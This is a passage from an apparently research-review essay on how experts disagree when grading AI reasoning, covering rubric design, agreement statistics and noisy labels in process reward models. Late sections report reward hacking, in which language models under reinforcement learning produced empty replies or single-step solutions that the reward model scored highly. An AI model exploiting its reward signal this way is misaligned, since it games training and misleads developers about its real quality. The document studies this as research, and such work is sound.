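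The case for the first reading is strongest where the question is factual. A mathematician who doubts a real theorem, for example, only needs to look it up. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues against relying on agreement as a test of label quality, but one of its examples supports adjudication. Two experts judged whether texts were factually consistent, then discussed every case on which they differed, and their kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851. A discussion that aims at consensus is bound to raise agreement, so the higher kappa is weak evidence of accuracy. But the experts probably could not have settled so many disputes if most had rested on incompatible values.

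Discussion does not always resolve disagreement, even among specialists looking at the same physical evidence. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, expert breast pathologists examined ten difficult slides for abnormal cells and voted before and after consensus meetings. The vote on one slide went from 9–4 to a unanimous 11–0. Another went from 7–6 to 5–4, and a third from a 10–3 majority for abnormality to a 6–3 majority against it. Fewer pathologists voted the second time, so absences may explain some of the change. A project that adjudicates its labels would have recorded one answer for each of these three slides.

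Supporters of the second reading object to this. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education, in which one expert considers a tutor's hint helpful support and another thinks it gives away the answer. Both views may be defensible, and forcing the experts to agree removes a real ambiguity from the data. In the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries, when A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, the mean is 3, which is neither psychiatrist's opinion. The average would still rank the responses largely by A's and B's scores, but it would hide that one of the three experts found nearly all of them inadequate, and for a reason that a developer could have acted on.

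The best attempt to separate error from lasting differences in judgement comes from outside AI evaluation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task much like checking a single step of reasoning. The annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether the reasons, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written each one.

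The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own labels. Some of the others were simple mistakes. In one example, a sentence put the price of a newspaper insert as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators had to decide whether it followed that an insert can cost as much as $5. One said yes, apparently confusing cents with dollars, and later rejected that answer. Another said that the sentences contradicted each other and later rejected that label too, although two colleagues found the reasoning acceptable.

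When the researchers removed the labels that annotators had withdrawn, alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Removing disputed labels is bound to raise alpha, but the first increase is still informative because the annotators were rejecting their own labels. Error explained part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The researchers had chosen sentences that earlier annotators had disputed, so error would account for a different share of the disagreement in ordinary material.

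In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the same data to examine whether the remaining differences followed a pattern. They modelled how the chance that one annotator would accept another's label depended on the writer, the judge, the item and the pairing of writer and judge. Most of the variation should come from the items if everyone is aiming at the same truth and some items are hard, but from the judges and the pairings if people apply their own standards.

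The judge and the item both mattered much more than who wrote the label. The standard deviation on the model's scale was 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for particular pairings and 0.13 for the writers of the labels, though the figures for people are very uncertain because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual standards describe the task better than a single shared truth. They also point out that a stable pattern does not prove that several answers are valid, since two people may agree because they share a bad habit.

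This limits the second reading in general. A grader who has never learned that a theorem needs a certain condition will pass the same faulty proof every time, so consistency doesn't show whether a grader is applying a principle or repeating a mistake. Graders of reasoning traces can get facts wrong, such as whether an equation is true, or they can apply different standards for how much a trace may leave unproved. The mathematicians who still accepted a disputed calculus proof after reading an objection were applying a standard of this kind.

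### Asking graders to mark the same work twice

Neither of the two 2026 studies of medical responses can separate occasion noise from lasting differences, because each doctor graded each response only once. A study would separate the two if graders re-marked a sample of the same responses some weeks later, without seeing their earlier labels.

For yes-or-no labels the calculation is simple. If a grader reverses their own label on a share R of the items, and two different graders disagree on a share D, then

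share of disagreement due to occasion noise = R / D

Two HealthBench physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases. If physicians also reversed themselves on 11% of cases when they graded them again, half of the disagreement would be occasion noise, meaning variation in the same person's grades from one time to the next, and averaging several grades would reduce it. If they reversed themselves on only 2%, more than 90% of the disagreement would reflect lasting differences between physicians, and averaging would blend different standards or repeat the same mistakes. Re-marking 200 cases would be enough to estimate a reversal rate of 11% with a margin of error of about four percentage points, provided that the cases were independent. Graders who remembered their first answers would look more consistent than they were, so the time between gradings would have to be long enough for them to forget.

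Having annotators mark the same work twice would be especially useful for first-error labels. In the physics pilot, two annotators named the same step only 43.4% of the time, and nobody knows how often either would have named the same step again. If each repeated their own choice only 50% of the time, two annotators could not be expected to match more than about half the time even if they shared a standard, and most of the apparent disagreement would come from individual inconsistency. A repeat rate of 95% would instead mean that the annotators were applying different rules or consistently making different mistakes.

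Researchers could distinguish oversights from differences in standards by showing each grader the other's written reason in the disputes that remain after the second marking. A grader who had overlooked a false equation would normally concede, but one who thought an unproved lemma was acceptable might understand the objection and still keep the original mark.

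## What changing the rubric does to agreement

When graders disagree because they apply different standards, researchers can try to settle the standard in advance by rewriting the rubric. Most studies use only one version of the rubric, so there is little direct evidence of how much rewriting it improves agreement.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) reports one of the few before-and-after comparisons. Three specialists, paid $250 an hour, judged each model response to questions about images. For college-level and mathematics questions, they checked the intermediate reasoning of solutions that had reached the right answer. For captions and general requests, they judged whole responses.

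After several pilots, the researchers rewrote the instructions. Annotators now had to count major omissions as well as errors, so a mathematical solution with a gap in its logic was inadequate. They also had to ignore minor or ambiguous points. In a pilot, some annotators had questioned whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which the picture did not clearly show.

The share of correctness judgements on which all three annotators agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75. When three people answering yes or no are not unanimous, they split two to one, so one of the three pairs still agrees. Agreement between two annotators therefore rose from about 74% to 83%. Annotators also compared pairs of responses, and the share of these comparisons without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

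Some of this gain may be due to chance, because annotators who ignore minor faults will probably answer "yes" more often. Three people who each say "yes" at random 60% of the time will be unanimous in 28% of cases, but at 80% this rises to 52%. Practice during the pilots could also have raised agreement. Still, the new instructions settled whether a missing justification counts as an error, which careful graders disagree about.

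In HealthBench, the criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. That figure comes from comparing criteria already in use and does not measure the effect of rewriting one, so wording could still affect agreement.

### One overall score or many yes-or-no questions

Graders using a holistic rubric give a single judgement of the whole work, while those using an analytic rubric judge each criterion separately. Yes-or-no criteria leave graders less room to differ in strictness, but the sum of their answers may not match the experts' overall opinion.

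Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared two ways of grading using existing data on how well models follow instructions. Three experts had scored 250 outputs from 1 to 5 and had also answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers ranked the outputs by overall score and by the share of "yes" answers, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was about 0.53, which, if there were no ties, would mean the two methods ordered almost one pair in four differently, even though the same experts made both sets of judgements.

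A likely reason is that the share of "yes" answers weights every question equally, while an expert may consider one of them decisive. A proof with nine sound lemmas and one false one might score 90% on a checklist but fail to prove its theorem. Two mathematicians could agree on all ten answers and both reject that score.

Total scores can also hide disagreement about individual criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which covers student answers to four economics tasks, shows that human raters' agreement on the total score was stable even though their agreement on single criteria varied widely. Agreement on the criterion about the conclusion was extremely low in one task but ordinary in the other three, so the same criterion can work well for one question and badly for another.

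Some criteria are harder to agree on than others, but the differences are not always large. In *Autorubric* (2026), the disagreement rate was 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis and 21.5% for criteria about whether a text mentioned something. The researchers sorted the criteria by keywords and do not claim that rewording them would improve reliability.

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) compared how language models and experts graded medical students' summaries of patients. The models usually matched the experts more closely on yes-or-no items than on items with three levels. But the yes-or-no items were also more factual, and most of the summaries were factually correct, so the number of levels may not have caused the difference.

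### Turning a court judgment into a rubric

LEGIT, a collection of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative cases, is an attempt to give specialists narrow questions about legal reasoning. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn each court's judgment into a tree of issues, and corrected the trees for the 300 test cases by hand.

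In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue the insurer for payment after a death. Their claim and the court's final order are at the top of the tree. The issue below them is whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Each issue in the tree includes the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. One model considered whether the cause was external but wrongly decided that the person had choked, so a grader could credit the model with covering the issue but not with deciding it correctly.

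The final score is out of 10:

score = 5F + 2c / N + 3r / N

F is 1 if the model predicts the final order correctly and 0 otherwise. N is the number of issues below the top of the tree, c is the number the model covers, and r is the number it both covers and decides correctly.

Seven licensed lawyers, divided into two groups that could not communicate, marked model responses to 44 cases containing 300 issues. They accepted any legally equivalent argument when marking coverage, but were strict about conclusions. If the court had awarded money, the model had to give the same amount and the same starting date for interest. The lawyers spent 12.78 hours in total, or a little over a minute for each reading of an issue.

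Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups was 0.87, which is very high for expert judgements of reasoning. But Lee and colleagues calculated it from the total scores, and half of each total depends on whether the final order was right. Agreement on that alone could produce a high alpha.

Suppose that both groups always agreed on the final order and that half of the orders were right. The variance from this part of the score would be 5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25. Now suppose that their marks for the issues were completely unrelated, with a standard deviation of one point. Alpha would still be

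6.25 / (6.25 + 1) ≈ 0.86

The real lawyers presumably agreed on many of the issues, since they were checking specific conclusions. But the 0.87 cannot show how often they did. An alpha for the issue marks alone would reveal much more about reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also tested a coarser rubric, in which graders gave the whole trace a score from 0 to 10. The rubric defined scores of 0, 3, 7 and 10, and graders had the full court judgment. Every pair of graders agreed more when using the issue tree, but all of these graders were language models. No lawyers used the coarse rubric, so the comparison does not measure how much the tree helped them. The tree may also have raised agreement partly because it awards five points separately for the final order.

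The researchers achieved some of this clarity by removing cases likely to involve a judge's discretion, such as those about compensation for pain and suffering or each side's share of the blame, on which lawyers probably disagree more. They also kept some difficult matters out of the score, which gives no credit for a good argument that the court did not discuss and does not directly penalise a false citation. Lee and colleagues left citations out because graders would often have rejected valid ones. For a single legal rule, the researchers found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers, but each judgment cited only one or two of them.

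### Matching each criterion to a step

A developer who wants to train a model on its reasoning also needs to know which step earned or lost each point. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had GPT-5 write a separate rubric for each of about 16,000 mathematics problems, after comparing correct and incorrect solutions. For example, one problem gives

x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4

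and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The rubric gives credit for multiplying the equations to get 12, and for expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy). It treats forgetting the 2 as a known mistake. The answer is 10.

Two of the researchers and a language model independently applied these rubrics to 100 solutions, with 664 rubric items in total. For each item, they judged whether the solution met a criterion or made a known mistake. The human and model judgments matched on 89.3% of items, with a kappa of 0.76. When both named a step for an item, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. These figures compare people with a model, so they do not show how often two mathematicians would agree.

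The drop from 89.3% to 80.7% looks like another case in which localisation is harder than judging the whole. But chance matches are rarer for steps than for yes-or-no items. In a separate sample from the study, solutions averaged about five steps. If each side had picked one of five steps at random, they would have matched 20% of the time, and the chance-corrected agreement would be

(0.807 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.76

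This equals the kappa for the items, although the calculation is rough because rubric items probably cluster in certain steps. Both figures are far higher than the physicists' agreement on the first error. Finding the line where a solution expands a known product is much easier than searching pages of physics for an unknown mistake.

### Disagreement about what belongs in the rubric

Criteria written for one problem can settle details that general criteria leave open, such as whether a particular theorem needs a proof. But someone has to decide these details for every problem, and another specialist might decide them differently.

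In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians independently write a rubric for each of 823 patient encounters. The clinicians chose and weighted their own criteria, usually about five. A language model then used both rubrics to score ten AI-written clinical notes on each encounter, which record the consultation rather than a model's reasoning.

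The two clinicians' rubrics often ranked the notes differently. Across seven versions of the note-writing system, the median tau ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. If there were no ties, this would mean the rubrics put 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order. The median change was zero when the model scored the same note again with the same rubric, so random scoring error was not the main cause of the disagreement.

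Shah and colleagues kept a rubric only if it consistently scored its author's favourite note above the author's least favourite, so each rubric reflected at least part of its author's opinion. Every rubric also had to cover completeness and avoid repeating the patient's chart, and clinicians could begin with a ready-made draft. Agreement might have been even lower if clinicians had written their rubrics from scratch. On the other hand, agreement was lowest for the three most recent versions of the system, whose notes were mostly good and therefore hard to rank. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, funded the rubric writing and employed several of the researchers.

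Rubrics written by software vary too. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compares three independently generated rubrics for each programming task. When a model scored the same code change repeatedly with one rubric, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.0200. Between rubrics it was 0.0814, about four times as large. The three rubrics separated better submissions from worse ones about equally well on average, but their results on individual tasks often differed, which a developer who checked only the average would miss.

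Sharing only the headings of a rubric can increase agreement. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), language models that wrote their own rubrics gave scores with an average correlation of about 0.24. Giving them the same dimension names but no shared criteria more than doubled their agreement. The effect may be weaker in people, but two experts who use the same form may also agree partly because it directs them to the same features.

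A fixed rubric can move a dispute from the graders to the people who write the rubric, as with VERA-MH's rule on chatbots that do not remind users they are AI. In LEGIT, the court makes most of the decisions that a rubric writer would otherwise make, and a lawyer who thinks the court was wrong must still grade the model against the court's conclusion. To find out how much the results depend on who writes the rubric, researchers could have several experts each write one for the same traces and publish the ranking each rubric produces.

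### Comparing two solutions

Graders can choose the better of two solutions instead of scoring each one separately. A strict grader and a lenient one may then agree, because neither has to assign points.

Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, showed 38 mathematicians pairs of proofs written by people and asked which better explained why the result holds. All nine proofs in the study concerned the same cubic equation. Each mathematician made 20 comparisons, and the researchers fitted them to the Bradley–Terry model:

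P(i beats j) = exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ))

Here bᵢ is the estimated explanatory value of proof i. To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the mathematicians into two halves, estimated the values from each half, and correlated the results. The average correlation was 0.88 at the University of Auckland, 0.91 at Rutgers University and 0.95 for all the mathematicians together.

In an earlier study, 112 mathematicians rated a proof using 20 adjectives, and their ratings showed no sign of such high agreement. Mejía Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the method. But the studies also covered different qualities, since "explanatory" was not one of the 20 adjectives.

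The high correlations are between panels of mathematicians, not individuals. Each half contained eight mathematicians at Auckland and at Rutgers, and 19 in the combined sample. From these correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability for one mathematician of about 0.48 at Auckland, 0.56 at Rutgers and 0.48 in the combined sample. These figures are approximate because each mathematician saw a different random selection of pairs. The proofs were also easier to rank because they varied greatly, from a one-line factorisation to a computer approximation.

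Graders who agree on a winner may have chosen it for a reason the researchers did not intend. Two of the proofs used the same mathematical argument, but one gave more detail. The researchers had told the mathematicians not to consider how a particular audience would receive a proof, but the fitted values of 1.52 and −0.18 mean that a mathematician would choose the shorter version about 85% of the time.

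Comparisons also cannot show whether the better solution is good enough, since both proofs in a pair may be invalid. Nor do they put scores for different problems on the same scale. Schmidt and colleagues had the same problem with search results. They used a language model's comparisons to rank the documents for each query, then used its answers to five yes-or-no criteria to put all the queries on a common scale. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. A developer could similarly rank solutions by comparison and set the pass mark with a few yes-or-no questions, but would still need separate labels for the steps.

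### Practice examples and the option to be unsure

Graders can also learn a rubric by marking practice examples and discussing their differences. Stadler and colleagues used scores from two experts who had first rated and discussed 25 student summaries. Such practice can reveal ambiguous wording before the main grading begins, but it may also make the graders conform to each other.

Stadler and colleagues tested whether examples help language models grade. For Mistral Large, three scored examples lowered average agreement with the experts from 0.82 to 0.73. When they added the reasons for the scores and told the model to think step by step, agreement rose to 0.85. The other three models improved with the scores alone, and further with the reasons. People may learn differently, but a new grader who sees a score without a reason still has to work out which feature of the answer earned it.

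Some rubrics let graders express doubt. Schmidt and colleagues allowed annotators to answer "Either" to two of their four questions, which produced a half grade. Yasunaga and colleagues let annotators call two responses equally good, and excluded the pairs that most annotators rated this way. How these options affect measured agreement depends on how researchers treat the uncertain answers.

Suppose two graders mark 200 steps. They agree on 160 clear ones and have to guess on the other 40. If they must choose "correct" or "error", their guesses will match on about 20 of the 40, for an overall agreement of 90%. Now suppose each grader may answer "unsure" and independently does so on half of the borderline steps.

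| Treatment of borderline steps | Steps counted | Matching labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders must choose "correct" or "error" | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| "Unsure" counts as a third label | 200 | 175 | 87.5% |
| Researchers drop any step that either grader marked "unsure" | 170 | 165 | 97% |

The graders know the same amount in every row. The 97% describes only the steps on which both were willing to commit themselves.

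### Adding graders instead of changing the rubric

If a better rubric is not available, researchers can average the scores of more graders. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be. If r, the ICC for one grader, is 0.269, which is within the range of the psychiatrists' scores for mental-health responses, the average of three graders has a reliability R of

R = (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.807 / 1.538 ≈ 0.525

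To find k, the number of graders that a target requires, one can rearrange the formula:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For a reliability of 0.80, k is 10.87, so the panel needs eleven graders.

| ICC for one grader | Reliability with three graders | Graders needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.22 | 42 |
| 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 2 |

As the table shows, a rubric that raised the ICC from 0.269 to 0.50 could be worth the effort, because a project could then reach the same reliability with four specialists per trace instead of eleven. The formula assumes that the extra graders resemble the original ones and make their errors independently.

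A reliability of 0.80 means that a second panel of similar graders would give similar averages, not that the averages are right. If every grader's score contains a shared error B and an individual error with standard deviation S, then

average squared error = B² + S² / k

Averaging scores from more graders reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the error they share. With a shared error of half a point and individual errors of one point, the typical error falls from about 1.12 points for one grader to 0.58 for eleven. Adding more graders cannot bring it below 0.5.

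In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers clarified the rubric clauses on which language models disagreed. The models then agreed more with one another, but not detectably more with people. In preliminary checks, two models both judged that a response met a HealthBench criterion requiring it to ask no follow-up questions, although the response consisted entirely of follow-up questions.

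## What disagreement does to training on reasoning steps

Few developers can afford to have eleven specialists grade every trace. They usually collect one label per step, train a process reward model on many thousands of these labels, and expect the graders' mistakes to average out. Whether they do depends on why the graders disagree.

### From a label to a reward

A process reward model reads a problem and a solution up to the end of some step, and outputs a probability r that the step is correct. The developer compares r with the grader's label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one, and adjusts the model to reduce

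loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model gets this feedback only at the end of each step. If graders label similar steps differently, the loss is lowest when the model's score, r, equals the share of graders' labels that are 1 (accepted). A kind of step that graders accept 70% of the time should therefore score about 0.7.

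Developers can have a language model write many solutions to a problem and keep the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-N. They can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring steps more likely in future. Mistakes in the reward model matter more in reinforcement learning, because the language model can learn to produce whatever text the reward model overrates.

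### PRM800K

Most work on process reward models goes back to PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at OpenAI from solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, and described it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A DeepMind team had trained a process reward model the year before, but on only 1,560 solutions.

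Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and every other step was negative. A correct calculation that was hard to check therefore counted as negative. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a similar rule, under which a step is bad if checking it takes extensive effort. Yeadon's physicists marked only false statements, so they would have passed a correct step that was hard to check.

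For nearly all of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. The researchers mostly chose solutions with a wrong answer that their current reward model rated highly, since it had the most to learn from these.

To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers then slipped 10 to 20 more test problems into each batch and removed labellers whose quality fell too far. These checks measured how well labellers agreed with the researchers, not how well they agreed with each other.

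Given 100 solutions to each of a set of recent exam questions, the resulting reward model picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, and process supervision again did better. But in that experiment their large reward model supplied all the labels, so every label followed one standard, and the result can't show how much disagreement between human graders would harm training.

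### How many labels are wrong

A simple model turns an agreement rate into an error rate. Suppose that every step has one right label, and that each grader gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the other grader. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

and, if graders are right more often than not,

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

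In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng and colleagues found that pairs of physicians gave the same label to 84.7% of steps, which implies that e, the rate at which a physician mislabels steps, is about 8.3%. At that rate, a physician would label all ten steps of a trace correctly 42% of the time (0.917¹⁰), so 58% of ten-step traces would contain at least one wrong label.

| Agreement between two graders | Wrong labels (e) | Ten-step traces with a wrong label | Fifty-step traces with a wrong label |
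|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 23% | 73% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 42% | 93% |
| 84.7% | 8.3% | 58% | 99% |

When faulty steps are rare, a grader with an e of 8.3% can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are faulty. The grader would flag about 46 of those, but also about 79 of the 950 sound steps, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be false. Real graders probably miss faults more often than they wrongly flag sound steps, which would make the flags more trustworthy and the unflagged steps less so.

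The assumptions behind these figures are doubtful. The physicians started from the same machine-written labels, so they may have accepted some of the same mistakes. If they did, their true error rate would be higher than 8.3%.

Graders also find some steps much harder than others. Suppose the physicians always labeled the easy steps correctly and guessed on the hard ones. Disagreement of 15.3% would then mean that 30.6% of steps were hard and that half of those, 15.3% of all steps, were mislabeled. But if the hard steps were all in the same few traces, most traces would have no wrong labels. The 8.3% is therefore close to the lowest error rate the agreement figure allows, while the 58% could be too high or too low.

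The independence assumption also fails when researchers mark every step after the first error as incorrect, as the DeepMind team did, because a single disagreement about where that error is changes several labels.

### Random mistakes and rival standards

If the mistakes really are random, a reward model can tolerate many of them. Sound steps have an average label of 1 − e, faulty steps have an average label of e, and the difference between them is

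(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With e at 8.3%, a well-trained reward model would give sound steps about 0.92 and faulty ones about 0.08. The signal shrinks to 0.83 of its full size, but sound steps still score higher. A developer can make up for this by collecting roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 44% more here.

Random mistakes can still cause problems when the developer combines the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them to get the probability that every step is correct. A flawless fifty-step solution would score 0.917⁵⁰, or about 0.013, while a ten-step solution with one faulty step would score higher, at about 0.038. This assumes that the reward model has learned the noisy proportions exactly, and solutions to the same problem seldom differ so much in length, but this kind of noise does favour shorter solutions.

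More data is also a less reliable remedy for noisy labels in practice. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume in their theory that labels flip independently at random, though they acknowledge that real noise varies from step to step. Training on a random quarter of 565,096 solutions to problems with images came fairly close to training on all of them. Training on a tenth matched the full set when the selection favoured solutions that mixed sound and faulty steps and whose "correct" labels were reliable.

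More data does not help when graders apply different standards. Suppose half of a project's mathematicians require a proof of every lemma, the other half accept a plausible lemma without proof, and each grader is consistent. The reward model will learn to give plausible but unproved lemmas a score of 0.5, which matches neither group's view, and ten times as many labels will only make that 0.5 more precise. If the developer multiplies the scores, a solution that relies on three such lemmas would score 0.125, whereas the strict mathematicians would reject it and the lenient ones would accept it.

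If the developer hires only strict mathematicians, the model will learn their standard. It would be worse if strict graders happened to label the geometry problems and lenient ones the algebra. The model could then learn that lemmas need proofs in geometry but not in algebra, when the difference came only from how graders were assigned to problems.

The agreement rate can't distinguish random mistakes from a split between two schools of graders. If two equally large schools dispute 30.6% of the steps and agree on the rest, two graders picked at random will agree 84.7% of the time, as they would if each made random mistakes on 8.3% of steps. A developer who assumed the mistakes were random would buy more labels, even though the project needed a decision about lemmas.

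Researchers usually make that decision through quality checks, without discussing it. In the DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) removed annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about 20% of their data. Such a filter excludes careless annotators, but also careful ones who apply a minority standard.

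Expert labels can still be valuable. In *MedPRMBench*, adding physician review to the training data raised the reward model's detection rate for faulty steps by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on sound traces from 5.6% to 2.1%. However, the test labels came from the same review process as the training labels, so these gains show that the model learned one panel's standard. The gains might have been smaller if a different panel had labeled the test set.

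### Labels estimated from the final answer

Many developers avoid human graders by using Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates each step's label by random sampling. A language model continues the solution from the end of a step several times, perhaps eight, and the researchers count how many continuations reach the known answer. Under the most common rule, the step is labeled correct if at least one does.

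A step's correctness can be estimated by testing whether a particular model can still reach the answer from there. This removes disagreement between human graders by changing what "correct" means, since a grader decides whether the step itself is sound. A false equation will look correct if the model notices and fixes it, and a sound step towards a hard proof will look wrong if the model can't finish the proof.

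*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake by a reward model trained on estimated labels. The model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that wrongly treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime, and only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3. The estimated labels matched PRM800K's human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations used to estimate them.

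The estimates also depend on which model continues the solution. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two different models, the labels matched on 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions. Labelling with models therefore replaces disagreement between graders with disagreement between models, which is easier to overlook because most projects use only one model.

Some of the mismatch with human labels reflects a reasonable difference of purpose. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, found that some steps people had marked wrong in PRM800K only slightly reduced the chance of a right answer. They therefore labelled a step by how much it changed that chance, calling it incorrect if it cut the chance by at least half. This resembles a load-bearing rule, but it depends on whether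 a model would recover from the error, not on whether the written argument needs the step.

A third option is to have a language model judge the steps directly, but these judges also disagree on some steps. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for information, had a stronger model audit the labels its usual model had written. Kappa between the two models was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up just a tenth of the audit, and the judges had to decide whether each thought added "new useful information", which people would probably disagree about too.

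### Finding errors and picking answers

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the best-known comparison of the three kinds of label. The team trained reward models on each kind and tested them in two ways. In the first test, the reward model had to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones. In the second, it chose one of eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers checked only the final answer.

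| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking a right answer from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Estimated from final answers | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Estimated, in an older public dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| No reward model, most common answer | – | – | 66.2% |

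The reward model trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, although it had the fewest labels. It was the worst of the three main models at picking answers, but by only one point, and the model trained on older estimated labels did worse still. Choosing the most common answer worked better than using any of the four reward models. The human labels covered different solutions from the other two main sets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who did the labelling from the effect of which solutions were labelled.

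The order reverses partly because the second test doesn't measure reasoning. A reward model may lose a point for correctly rejecting a solution that has a faulty argument but a right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer through an error. On average, the model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of them, while the one trained on the older estimated labels found it in 3.8%. A developer who judges step labels only by how many right answers they help select could therefore conclude that careful human grading isn't worth the money.

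The researchers then kept only the solutions for which the estimate and the language-model judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% remained, and a reward model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A larger training run with the same filter produced a model that reached an F1 of 73.5 and picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, finally beating the method of choosing the most common answer. Agreement between two imperfect labellers is a useful sign of quality, but the filter discards many of the hard cases that a reward model might learn the most from.

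### Correcting labels and doing without them

Researchers can also try to repair noisy labels during training. Xie and colleagues started with estimated labels and used a language model to detect continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled. They stopped counting those continuations as evidence that the step was right. Then they trained a reward model, replaced any label that differed sharply from the reward model's prediction, and repeated the process.

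The F1 for finding errors rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first repair and 57.4 after the second. The final score is about what the Qwen team achieved with PRM800K, and it required no new human labels. The gain shows that much of the noise in estimated labels can be removed. The study did not include disagreement between experts, so its results are weak evidence about it. The second repair could be harmful if applied to expert labels, because the reward model would treat a consistent minority view as noise and replace it with the majority's.

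In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without step labels or final answers. They gave a language model several solutions at once, with each step marked right or wrong according to a guess about where that solution's first error lay. They scored the guesses by the probability the language model assigned to those marks, and trained the reward model to make guesses that scored well.

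When choosing one of eight answers, this reward model scored 60.1%, against 60.0% for one trained in the same setup on PRM800K's human labels. Its average F1 for finding errors was about 48, lower than the Qwen team's result with human labels. Without human graders, the grading standard comes from whatever the language model learned in its own training, and there is no record of votes to show where experts would dispute it.

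In reinforcement learning, a language model rewarded by the reward model trained on human labels soon learned to write empty or nearly empty replies, which that reward model scored highly. With the unsupervised reward model, training either finished without such a collapse or failed later and more mildly, with the language model writing one sensible opening step and then stopping.

To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model by the ordinary method, but on labels produced by the unsupervised one. The empty replies disappeared, but the language model now wrote its whole solution as a single step. The researchers conclude that the pattern of labels mostly determines which weakness a model exploits. They did not test whether disagreement among PRM800K's labellers affected this, and the two sets of labels differ in many other ways.

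### Rewarding only the answer

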